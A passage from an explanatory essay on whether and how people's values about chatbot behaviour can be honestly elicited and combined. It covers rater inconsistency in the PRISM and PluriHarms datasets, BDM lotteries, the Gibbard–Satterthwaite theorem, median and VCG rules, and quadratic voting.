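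The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. This would explain why people may choose one option but rate the rejected one higher. It would also explain why people choose differently when the same treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate.

Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information about a person's values. A user might favour caution when a question mentions overdoses, and helpfulness when it mentions patients who can't reach a doctor. She may care about both without having decided how to weigh them. Her answer then depends partly on her values and partly on what the question's writer chose to mention.

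### How steady are ratings of AI?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two sets of ratings. One, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbots' replies. The other comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot for harmfulness from 0 to 100. A language model had written the requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful, and the average ratings broadly followed that order, so the ratings as a whole were far from random.

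Ghafouri and colleagues used software to pick out pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent in the main analysis, as were 55% of about 44,000 pairs in a later check.

Similar items may deserve different scores, so exact repeats are better evidence. The researchers found 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. However, all 25 non-attitudes involved factual questions or small talk, such as greetings and thanks. Only four cases were about contested values,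 and they classed three of those as constructed preferences. People with no opinion on the right reply to "Hello" may therefore still have firm views on subjects such as medical advice.

PluriHarms had three pairs of requests that asked for much the same thing in different words, though no exact repeats. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. Still, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other.

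The researchers then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the overall results. They measured how much each person's PluriHarms scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random selections of that person's scores. They treated a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13 points higher than the other half's. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6 to 7 points, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

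They also simulated a smaller project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the verdict on 18.6% of requests, but this figure appears to add the two counts. Keeping only the consistent raters changed the verdict on about 11%.

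Even 11% would matter to a developer who trained a chatbot on these verdicts. But most PluriHarms requests are borderline by design, so their verdicts are easy to change. The ratio may also penalise careful raters. Someone who gives a mild privacy question 20 and a serious one 90 varies more within the theme than someone who gives both 90, and so may count as less consistent. This could partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher scores.

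Ghafouri and colleagues say the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, though inattention may explain some of it. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predict who will be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen for it. They suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of the items twice, which they estimate would add 5% to 10% to the cost. This would identify inconsistent raters, but not raters who consistently interpret a word differently from each other, such as one who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean comforting.

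### What rewards can and cannot fix

Rewards can make answers worse even when the truth is known and a proper scoring rule is available. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that chance. The students' chance of winning $8 depended on their report and the urn's colour. Paying them this way is the repair for risk aversion described earlier.

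If the chance of red was 80%, an honest report gave a student a 96% chance of the prize if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue, or 84% overall. A report of 70% changed these chances to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. Misreporting therefore lowered the student's overall chance by only one percentage point, but raised it by 15 points if the urn was blue.

All the students heard that honest reports would give them the best chance of winning. Among those who also saw the exact chances, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% among those who did not. The errors in the first group tended towards 50%. In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the data and confirmed this tendency.

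Danz and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which rewarding accuracy worked better than offering no reward, so their result is no reason to give up on incentives. But when Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared methods online in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, schemes that reward honesty in theory did not always produce better data than simple unpaid questions. Danz and colleagues could detect the false reports because they had told the students the right answer, which a company asking about values cannot do.

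A well-designed reward can still give people a reason to be honest and to think harder, and thinking harder may help some of them settle on a view. But it can't ensure that they have a stable value to report. The user described earlier can get a stricter chatbot with a probability equal to her report r, at a charge of r²/2 dollars. On Monday, after reading about an overdose, she would pay 80 cents for the stricter version, so her best report is 0.8. On Thursday, after the chatbot refuses to tell her how much fever medicine to give her child, she would pay only 20 cents, so her best report is 0.2. Both reports are honest, and raising the stakes would not help the company choose between them.

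## Can people be made to reveal values by receiving what they ask for?

If a user who reports a value of r dollars gets a stricter chatbot with probability r and is charged r²/2 dollars, she does best to report what she would actually pay for it. Few people would see this from the formula, so economists usually run an equivalent procedure that doesn't need one. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described it in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964), and experimenters call it the BDM procedure.

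### Naming a price

Suppose a user would pay up to $12 for a year of the stricter version. The company asks for the highest price she would pay, then draws a price at random between $0 and $20. She buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than her stated price. Otherwise, she pays nothing and keeps the ordinary version. Her answer affects whether she buys, but not what she pays if she does.

If she overstates her value as $15, the result changes only when the drawn price is between $12 and $15. She might then pay $14 for something worth $12 to her. If she understates it as $9, the result changes only when the drawn price is between $9 and $12, and she might then miss the chance to buy for $10. Either lie changes the result in 15% of draws and costs her an average of $1.50 in those draws, or 22.5 cents across all draws. If the company draws the price between $0 and $1 instead, a user who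 states r buys with probability r and pays r²/2 on average, which is the charge in the formula.

In *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, Healy (2020) recommends presenting the procedure as a list of choices. His example has 2,000 questions, each offering a cheeseburger or a sum of money, from one cent up to $20. The experimenter picks one question at random and gives the participant whatever she chose. To save time, the participant only names the sum at which she would switch from the burger to the money, and the experimenter fills in the rest. If she lies about the switch point, some of the answers will give her the option she likes less, and one of those may be picked. This holds whatever her attitude to risk.

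### Replacing money with chances

A dollar price depends on how much money a person has as well as how much she wants the thing. The procedure can avoid this by replacing dollars with chances of getting something else she wants.

Dana, a hypothetical user, is about to receive an AI assistant in one of three styles: brief, chatty or formal. She likes brief most and formal least. On a scale where brief is 1 and formal is 0, chatty has a utility u of 0.7 for her, which means she likes it exactly as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of brief and a 30% chance of formal.

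The company knows how she ranks the styles but not her u, so it asks her for u and she reports r. It then draws a number q uniformly at random from 0 to 1. If q is below r, she gets the chatty style. Otherwise, she gets brief with probability q and formal with probability 1 − q.

The gamble is worth q to her, so she wants the chatty style when q is below 0.7 and the gamble when q is above it. A report of 0.7 gives her exactly that. In general, she gets the chatty style with probability r, which contributes ru to her expected utility. The gambles she gets when q is between r and 1 contribute the integral of q over that range, which is (1 − r²)/2. In total she expects

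ru + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + u²)/2 − (u − r)²/2.

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when r equals u. A misreport therefore costs her (u − r)²/2. With u at 0.7, her chances are:

| Report | Chatty | Brief | Formal | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.725 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 70% | 25.5% | 4.5% | 0.745 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.725 |

The loss has the same quadratic form as the Brier rule. The forecaster who believed 0.7 and reported 0.9 expected to lose 0.04, and Dana loses half that.

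The resemblance arises because the forecaster and Dana both maximise a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities. A scoring rule sets the rewards so that the forecaster's choice reveals her probabilities, while Dana's lottery sets the probabilities so that her choice reveals her utilities. In *Elicitation of Subjective Probability Distributions and Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, Holt (1979) presented a general scoring rule for beliefs and showed that it could also reveal utilities if probabilities and utilities swapped roles.

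In *Responsive Lotteries*, Feige and Tennenholtz (2010) developed the idea for any number of options. In a responsive lottery, a person reports a utility for each option, and the report determines her chance of receiving each one. They saw no immediate equivalence with scoring rules, partly because the chances in a lottery must add up to one, while the payments in a scoring rule need not. Frongillo and Kash later found an equivalence.

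### Fixing the menu before the answer

Dana's lottery has a flaw if the company doesn't already know which style she likes most. If she likes brief most, she could still say that chatty is her favourite and that brief is her middle option, with a utility of 1. The company would then give her the brief style for certain.

The company can prevent this by drawing the menu before it looks at her answers. It picks one of the three styles at random as the certain option and draws the odds for a gamble between the other two. It then gives her the certain option or the gamble, whichever is better according to the numbers she reported. Lying can't get her a better menu, and it may lead the company to give her the option she likes less.

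The resulting probabilities match those of a rule that Feige and Tennenholtz derive by algebra. If Dana reports x for her middle option, she gets her favourite with probability (4 − x²)/6, the middle option with probability (1 + 2x)/6 and her least favourite with probability (1 − x)²/6. If she honestly reports 0.7, these are 58.5%, 40% and 1.5%. However, her exact number now matters only when chatty is the certain option, which happens a third of the time, so the loss from misreporting it is only a third as large as before.

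For more than three options, Feige and Tennenholtz suggest drawing three at random and running the lottery on those. Warren Smith proposes something similar in a post to a mailing list on election methods, and states that honesty is the single best strategy. But in his version, the certain option is whichever of the three the person rates in the middle, so Dana could use the same trick. Software that chooses each question based on earlier answers has a related weakness. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) points out that someone who understands the algorithm may answer the early questions strategically to influence the later ones.

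Even a sound lottery will sometimes give an honest person the option she likes least, and she may then wish she had lied. Feige and Tennenholtz note that with three or more options, no lottery can both reveal all of a person's utilities and always give her her favourite. The company could give Dana her favourite 99% of the time and run the lottery the other 1%, but she would then have little reason to rate the other options carefully.

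### Which questions can carry a reward

A company may want to know less than a user's full set of utilities, to save time or protect privacy. In *Constrained preference elicitation*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2021) work out which questions about a person's ranking are ones for which honest answers can be rewarded. They treat a question as a partition, which sorts all possible rankings into groups, and she answers by picking the group that contains her own. They require the honest answer to be strictly best whatever her attitude to risk.

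Asking for her favourite style passes this test if the company gives her the style she names. Asking for her full ranking also passes if the company draws two styles at random and gives her the one she ranked higher, because ranking any pair wrongly might get her the style she likes less.

Some questions fail the test even though they ask for less. Suppose the company asks Dana only whether the chatty style is her favourite. If she says yes, she gets it, and if she says no, a coin toss decides between the other two. Her honest answer is no, but if she dislikes risk enough, she will say yes to avoid an even chance of the formal style. Azrieli and colleagues show that no other reward fixes this. The only yes/no questions that can carry a strict reward are those that amount to a choice between two particular options.

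An earlier draft, *Coarse Preference Elicitation* (2019), gives the example of asking which of three options a person ranks in the middle. Dana, who ranks the brief style first and the formal style last, should answer "chatty", and so should a user with the opposite ranking. Dana can be sure this answer is no worse for her than any other only if it gives her at least as high a chance of the brief style. The other user likes brief least, so for him the chance must be no higher. The chance of brief must therefore be the same whatever they answer. The same reasoning applies to formal, and the chance of chatty is whatever remains, so the answer makes no difference to what either of them receives.

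Asking which option she likes least is a borderline case. If she names the formal style, the company can toss a coin to choose between the other two. This works if she believes the coin is fair, but if she suspects it is biased, another answer may give her better odds of getting the brief style. Azrieli and colleagues prove that when people may have their own views about the odds, a question can carry a strict reward only if its answer amounts to a set of choices from menus. A company that wants to know only whether chatty is a user's favourite must therefore either collect more information than it needs or do without the strict reward.

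### Whether people see that honesty pays

*Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* (Cason and Plott, 2012) tests whether people understand the BDM procedure. Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell a card that they could exchange for $2. The best answer is $2, but only a small share of participants gave it.

Cason and Plott conclude that some participants mistakenly thought sellers receive the price they name, which would make it sensible to ask for more than $2. Under the actual rules, someone who asks for $3 when the drawn price is $2.50 keeps a card worth $2 instead of selling it for $2.50. A researcher who didn't know the card's value might have taken these mistakes for real preferences, or for evidence that people's preferences depend on how a question is framed.

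*Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) broadly replicated the result. But when Burchardi and colleagues (2021) ran the procedure in the field, they found that about 86% of bids were rational, so the failure is not inevitable.

How the choices are presented may affect people's answers. Healy cites an experiment by Holt and Smith on beliefs, in which participants came closer to the correct answers when they saw the procedure as a list of choices. But in his own experiment with Brown, participants did not answer truthfully when the whole list was on one screen, though they did when each choice appeared on a separate screen in random order. He thinks people treat a list as one large choice. He still recommends the list for most purposes, because asking each question separately is rarely practical.

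Other errors would be harder to remove by explaining the rules better. The range of possible prices should not affect anyone's answer, yet *Payoff variance in preference elicitation with the BDM mechanism*, a trial registered for December 2025, describes the evidence that it does as overwhelming. A company that drew prices up to $50 might therefore get different answers from one that stopped at $20. People also tend to ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it. *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary* reports an experiment that tested who understood the procedure and found that this gap does not depend on misunderstanding. Both prices may be honest, in which case the procedure has measured two values for the same object and cannot show which is right.

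The reward for precision is also small. If the whole difference between the brief and formal styles is worth $10 to Dana, misreporting her 0.7 as 0.9 costs her 20 cents in the first lottery and about 7 cents in the safer one. The students in Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's experiment faced similarly small penalties for misreporting, and many gave false reports.

### A style for one user

The choice of an assistant's style suits this method well because the company can deliver any of the three styles, and the result affects the user but has little effect on anyone else. The company would have to stop her from switching styles for at least a few months afterwards, or the lottery would not matter to her.

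The developer would need to do this with only some of its users. Feige and Tennenholtz give the example of an employer that wants to buy gift certificates for its staff from one of two shops. It runs lotteries for a small random sample of employees, who keep whatever they win, and uses their reports to choose the shop for everyone else. A developer could choose its default style in the same way. People in the sample would have no reason to distort their answers if they did not care which style other users got.

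The number Dana reports is still a utility for an option, so it may depend on her beliefs. She may like the brief style because she values her time, or because she wrongly believes that it makes fewer mistakes. Before the trial of the medical chatbot, Ben would have reported a higher number than Ana for a version that answers questions about drug doses, because he expected fewer harmful answers. To measure how much Ana and Ben value a refusal itself, the company would have to offer them a gamble between a correct answer and a harmful one, but it can't guarantee that an answer is correct and must not give anyone a harmful one.

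The reports also don't show who cares more. Another user might report 0.7 for the chatty style and hardly mind which of the three he gets, while Dana minds a lot. Multiplying all of his utilities by a hundred wouldn't change his choices between lotteries, so lotteries can't be used to detect the difference. In the gift certificate example, the employer adds $50 and $100 in cash to the options as a common yardstick. But $50 is worth more to some employees than to others, so a company that adds up values in dollars has to either assume this doesn't matter or correct for it.

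### A rule for every model

Suppose the question is instead whether all AI models should refuse questions about drug doses. A company could offer each respondent a lottery over how strict her own chatbot will be. But a nurse might want her own chatbot to answer such questions and everyone else's to refuse. Her honest report in the lottery would show only how much she wants answers for herself, not whether she thinks all models should refuse.

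Experimenters can measure how much someone cares about other people when they can deliver what she chooses, so the difficulty isn't that her view concerns others. For example, to measure how much she values an outcome in which she gets $5 and another player gets $10, Healy would offer her a choice between that outcome and various chances of $20 for each of them, and then pay both players accordingly.

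Even then, the payments may not include everything she values. In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy measured people's utilities for the outcomes of a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. He found that many people cooperated although they knew it would bring them an outcome they liked less. He calls this largely irrational, but some of them may also have valued the act of cooperating, which a lottery over payments would miss.

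No company can deliver a rule for every model, because it controls only its own. Nobody can deliver a rule for AI in 2150 to a person who will be dead by then. A government could in principle draw one citizen at random, run her lottery and impose the result on everybody. Azrieli and colleagues show that honesty would still be each person's strictly best strategy, whatever the others reported. But with a million citizens, each person's answers would have a one-in-a-million chance of counting, so people would have little reason to think hard about them. The draw might also impose a rule that almost everyone opposes, since even an honest citizen's lottery sometimes picks the option she likes least.

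## Why does honesty break down when many people's values are combined?

A government could ask many people and combine their answers instead of drawing one citizen at random. Suppose three people each say how cautious all chatbots should be about drug doses, on a scale from −10 (answer everything) to 10 (refuse everything), and the government adopts the average. They really want 2, 3 and 7. If all three are honest, the average is 4. If the person who wants 7 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5, which is closer to what she wants.

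The other two can do the same. If each person keeps adjusting, the reports settle at −10, 9 and 10. The average is then 3, and nobody can get a result they prefer by changing their own report. The person who wants 3 reports 9, so we can learn very little from the reports about what anyone wants.

*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) tested averaging in a laboratory by having participants divide a budget among public projects. When the best strategy was easy to spot, participants made extreme proposals, as the theory predicts.

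Strategic reporting distorts the average less than it distorts the individual reports. *Assessing the extent of strategic manipulation* calculates how far strategic reports can move the average in a large population. If the honest average is in the middle of the scale, the strategic average will differ from it by at most about a fifth of the scale's length, which is four points in this example. Suppose 70% of people want 4 and the rest want about −9.3, so the honest average is 0. The first group will report 10 and the second −10, which gives an average of 4.

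The government could instead use the median, which is the middle report when they are sorted by size. With honest reports of 2, 3 and 7, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the last person reports 10. But this protection against exaggeration depends on an assumption about what people want, and without one almost no voting rule is safe.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, and voters may rank the options in any order, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets her favourite among the options that can win. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived this result from a broader theorem that also covers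 procedures without rankings, such as giving each option a score.

The theorem implies only that under any other rule, some voter will gain from lying in some situation. One example is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century method that gives options points according to their place on each ballot. Three panel members might use it to choose how a chatbot should respond to questions about drug doses: refuse to answer, refer users to a pharmacist, answer with a warning, or simply answer.

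| Ballot | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | Refuse | Refer | Warn | Answer |
| Maria | Refuse | Refer | Answer | Warn |
| Carla (honest) | Refer | Refuse | Warn | Answer |
| Carla (strategic) | Refer | Warn | Answer | Refuse |

If Carla is honest, "refuse" beats "refer" by 8 points to 7. If she moves "refuse" to the bottom of her ballot, it drops to 6 points and her favourite wins. *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules* (Baharad and Neeman, 2002) repeats a story that when someone raised this problem with Borda, he replied, "My scheme is intended only for honest men."

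Paul and Maria might expect this and move "refer" to the bottom of their ballots. If both also put "warn" second, "refuse" and "warn" tie with 6 points each. "Warn" could then win the tie-break, although all three members like it less than either "refuse" or "refer".

Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* gives several reasons to worry about strategic voting, though some people see it as a normal part of democracy. Well-informed voters gain influence over the rest, and everyone wastes effort on tactics. A popular option can also lose just because people expect it to, and then nobody finds out how popular it was. This last problem matters most to anyone who wants to learn what people value. Carla's second choice is "refuse", but anyone who read her strategic ballot would think she liked it least.

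### How the theorem relates to Arrow's

People often confuse this theorem with an earlier one by the economist Kenneth Arrow about whether a group can have a consistent ranking. Arrow's theorem assumes that everyone votes honestly. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785 that a group's ranking can be inconsistent because majority preferences can form a cycle. If three voters rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

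Arrow asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a group ranking and meets two conditions. If everyone has the same ranking, the group must have it too, and the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. He proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets both conditions.

The Borda count fails the second condition, which is why Carla could change the result. She ranked "refer" above "refuse" on both of her ballots but reversed the group's ranking of them by moving the other two options.

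Nisan uses this connection in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* to derive the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's. He considers a strategyproof rule under which any option can win. If one voter changes her ballot and the winner changes from "refuse" to "refer", her old ballot must have ranked "refuse" above "refer", and her new ballot must rank "refer" above "refuse". Otherwise, someone who truly held one of these rankings would do better to submit the other.

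We can then use the rule to build a group ranking. To compare two options, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and see which one wins. Because the rule is strategyproof, one of the two must win, the comparisons can't form a cycle, and each depends only on how voters rank those two options. The ranking therefore meets Arrow's conditions, so it has a dictator, who must also be the dictator of the original rule.

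Switching voters' rankings one at a time identifies Arrow's dictator. Suppose everyone starts by ranking "refuse" above "refer", and then each voter in turn reverses the two. At some point, one voter's switch reverses the group's ranking. Arrow's conditions imply that the same voter would be the turning point for any other pair.

Suppose this voter prefers "refer" to "warn", and we move "answer" between them on her ballot, to the bottom of the ballots of everyone who switched before her, and to the top of everyone else's. She and the earlier voters rank "refer" above "answer", and they are just enough voters for the group to do the same. Only the earlier voters rank "warn" above "answer", which is one voter too few. The group therefore ranks "refer" above "answer" and "answer" above "warn", so it must rank "refer" above "warn". Moving "answer" can't have affected how the group ranks "refer"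 and "warn", and the other voters could rank those two however they liked, so her preference alone decided the group's ranking of them.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a proof based on groups of voters who can together block an option. Under a strategyproof rule, the voters shared by two such groups can also block an option together. Repeating this step leads to smaller and smaller groups, until a single voter has all the power.

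### Adding chance or strength of feeling

The theorem does not cover rules that use chance. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) gives two strategyproof examples. One is to draw a ballot at random and choose its top option. The other is to draw two options at random and choose the one that a majority of ballots rank higher.

He calls both unattractive, but proves that every strategyproof rule based on rankings picks at random among similar rules, each of which either counts only one person's ballot or lets only two options win. By strategyproof, he means that honesty is best for a voter however strongly she feels about each option, as long as her feelings fit her ranking.

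Drawing two options can produce a pair that everyone dislikes. If a rule must never choose an option when everyone prefers the same alternative, and there are at least three options, only random dictatorship remains. Each person has a fixed chance of being the dictator, and the dictator's favourite wins.

Asking people how strongly they feel, as Dana's lottery did with the three styles of assistant, doesn't help if an option that is everybody's favourite must always win. Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that when people report a utility for each of three or more options, the only strategyproof rule is again random dictatorship, which uses only each person's favourite. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. Dana's lottery escapes this result only because it sometimes gives her an option that isn't her favourite.

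Dutta and colleagues show that random dictatorship can miss a popular compromise. For example, 1,000 voters might each have a different favourite among 1,001 options but share the same second choice. That compromise would beat any other option by 999 votes to 1, yet random dictatorship would never choose it. Drawing two options at random and voting between them is hardly better, because the compromise would be drawn only about 0.2% of the time.

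They also found that some other strategyproof rules exist if people can't notice very small differences in utility. But as the smallest noticeable difference shrinks towards zero, these rules approach random dictatorship.

Random dictatorship would collect honest first choices, and a view held by 30% of people would have a 30% chance of winning. But the honesty depends on ignoring every ballot except the one drawn. If a government also used the vote totals to set next year's policy, voters would again have a reason to misreport.

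### When the median works

The theorem doesn't apply to the median when each person has one ideal setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The person who wants 7 can't raise the median above 3 by reporting a higher number. She can change it only by reporting less than 3, which would move it further from 7. The same reasoning holds for any number of people.

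Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the rules of this kind that treat everyone equally, ask only for each person's ideal setting, and never choose a setting when everyone prefers another. Each takes the median of people's reports together with some fixed votes, called phantom votes. For three people there are two phantom votes. Phantom votes at −10 and 10 cancel out, so the result is the ordinary median, 3. If both are at 10, the result is 7, the highest of the three reports. If both are at 5, the result is 5.

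A government could therefore favour caution without giving anyone a reason to lie, by choosing the phantom votes before it sees the reports. People would also not need to agree on the distances between points on the scale, because the median depends only on the order of the settings.

The median ignores how much people care. If 51 people mildly prefer a setting of 3 and 49 desperately want 10, the result is 3. It would still be 3 if the 49 wanted 4. Whoever uses the median learns people's ideal settings, but not how much they would mind getting a different one.

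Some people's preferences also won't be single-peaked. A doctor might think that a chatbot should refuse all questions about doses or, failing that, answer them all, because half an answer is the most dangerous. If the other two people report −10 and 2, her honest report of 10 gives a median of 2. If she reports −10 instead, the median is −10, which she prefers to 2. The government could reject answers that don't fit the assumption, but as Conitzer and Walsh point out, this would only force such people to misreport.

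Policies also usually involve more than one scale. A government might have to decide both how often a chatbot refuses and how long its warnings are. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) covers this case, provided that what a person wants on one scale does not depend on the setting of the other. But someone may want long warnings only if the chatbot rarely refuses. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier result of theirs that, with such preferences, random dictatorship is again the only strategyproof rule that always respects a unanimous favourite, even if everyone has a single ideal combination of settings. Puppe and Rollmann tested a median rule adapted to budgets in the laboratory. Theory predicts that people will often be honest under this rule, but the results were mixed.

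### Charging people for the effect of their vote

Money offers another way around the theorem. A dollar amount shows how much someone cares, and a charge can discourage exaggeration. The best-known scheme is Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG), named after three economists.

Suppose a town of three residents is considering a stricter setting for its public chatbot. The change is worth $30 to one resident, while each of the other two would pay $10 to avoid it. They report these values, which add up to +$10, so the change goes ahead. Each resident then pays for any loss that their report causes the others. Without the first resident's report, the change would have failed and the other two would have been $20 better off in total, so she pays $20. The others pay nothing, because the change would have gone ahead without either of them.

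If one opponent claimed that the change would cost him $25, the change would fail. His claim would cost the other two a total of $20, so he would pay $20 to avoid a loss of $10. Likewise, if the change were worth only $15 to the first resident, she would have to claim more than $20 to get it, and would pay $20 for something worth $15.

Nisan explains why this works in general. After paying, each person is left with the total value of the decision to everyone, minus an amount that their own report can't affect. The scheme picks the option with the highest reported total, so if a person is honest, it picks the best option for them, given what the others have reported.

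To keep people honest, the town would have to send the first resident's $20 somewhere that none of the three cares about. Sharing it equally between the two who lost would seem fair, but one of them could then claim a loss of $15 instead of $10. The change would still go ahead, the first resident would pay $25, and he would get $12.50 instead of $10.

In other cases, the scheme collects too little. Suppose a project costs $100 and is worth $40 to each of three people, so it should go ahead. Any two of them together value it at only $80, so each person's report determines whether it goes ahead. Each pays the missing $20, which raises $60 and leaves the town $40 short.

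Changing the charges can't remove the difficulty in general. *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) proved that VCG schemes, in Groves's broad form, are the only ones that always choose the most valuable option and make honesty the best strategy whatever others report. For public decisions like these, none of them breaks even in every case.

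The scheme also fails if people cooperate. The two opponents could agree to claim losses of $40 each. The change would then fail, and neither would pay anything, because either claim would have been enough to defeat it without the other. One person who registered twice could do the same alone.

Even when everyone is honest, adding up dollars has the same drawback as with the gift certificates. If the first resident is rich, her $30 may matter less to her than $10 does to either of the others. The scheme also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person no matter how many she has already paid, which is unlikely if $20 is a large part of her weekly budget. Quadratic voting can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone an equal budget of credits, though it has others.

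### Large groups

In a large election, one person can rarely gain much from a strategic vote. Baharad and Neeman studied rules that, like the Borda count, give points for each place on a ballot. Under any such rule, the chance that one person or a small group of fixed size can profitably misreport falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. For a Borda count with three options, they put one person's chance at 22.5% with seven voters and 7.9% with 51.

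They assume that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, which makes close results more common than they would be if most people agreed. They also assume that a strategic voter knows how everyone else will vote. Carla's trick could backfire if "warn" turned out to be more popular than she thought. Baharad and Neeman conclude that if working out a strategy took even a little effort, most people in a large group would stay honest.

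Under some voting rules, a larger group doesn't reduce a single voter's power to change the result. For example, one rule elects any option that beats each of the others in a majority vote. If there is no such option, it picks between two options according to whether the number of first-place votes for one of them is odd or even, so one voter can change the result however many people take part.

Averaging is a less contrived exception. If 3,000 people set the chatbot's caution by averaging, someone who wants 7 and reports 10 raises the result by only 0.001. But that gain is certain whenever the average is too low for her, and she needs to know very little about the others to get it. A mild dislike of lying might be enough to keep her honest. If it isn't, the reports will be as extreme as they were in the group of three.

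Large groups also give people less reason to think about their answers, as in the draw for a single citizen. Green and Laffont, in *Imperfect Personal Information and the Demand Revealing Process*, propose asking only a sample of the population. Each respondent then has more influence, and so more reason to think. But she also has more to gain from exaggerating if the government averages the answers.

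### Organised groups

People who can't change the result alone can still change it together. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2013), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, worked out how large a group must be to do this. Under most common voting rules, a group much smaller than the square root of the number of voters can almost never change the winner, while a much larger group can almost always elect any option it likes. Between these sizes, a group's power grows smoothly as it gets larger.

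The square root of a million is 1,000, so a campaign with several thousand well-coordinated members might decide a vote of a million people. However, this result assumes that people vote independently and that every option has a real chance of winning. If voters favour one of two policies by 600,000 to 400,000, about 100,000 would have to switch sides to change the result. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) extends this analysis to groups of any size and to less favourable assumptions about how people vote.

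Some researchers have hoped that voters would find it too hard to compute a successful strategic ballot. Conitzer and Walsh describe proofs that this can be too hard under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and passes its ballots on to the voters' next choices. But such proofs concern the hardest possible cases. Under the Borda count, a voter who knows the other ballots can use a simple procedure to find a successful strategic ballot whenever one exists. Mossel and colleagues also take the smooth growth of a group's power as a sign that typical cases are easy.

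The median is harder for organised groups to manipulate. If everyone in a campaign wants a setting above the median, they can't raise it by exaggerating, because their honest reports are already above it. They would have to persuade or pay someone on the other side to report a higher number, or recruit extra respondents who share their view. Choosing respondents at random makes recruitment much harder. A campaign whose members make up 2% of the population can expect about two places in a random sample of 100, but they could be most of the respondents in an open online survey.

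## Does quadratic voting make it pay to say how strongly one cares?

The median doesn't reflect how much people care. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments do, but each person's charge depends on what everyone else reports. In quadratic voting, people buy votes for or against a proposal at prices they can see in advance. Buying v votes costs v² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The side with more votes wins.

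*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to return the money by splitting each voter's payment equally among the other voters. A voter's refund doesn't depend on her own votes, so it gives her no reason to buy more or fewer.

### Why the price is quadratic

Suppose a proposal is worth u dollars to a voter, and she thinks each vote she buys raises its chance of passing by p. Buying v votes adds puv to her expected gain and costs her v², so she expects to come out ahead by

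puv − v² = (pu/2)² − (v − pu/2)².

Only the last term depends on how many votes she buys, and it is zero when v = pu/2. If everyone has the same p, people therefore buy votes in proportion to how much they care.

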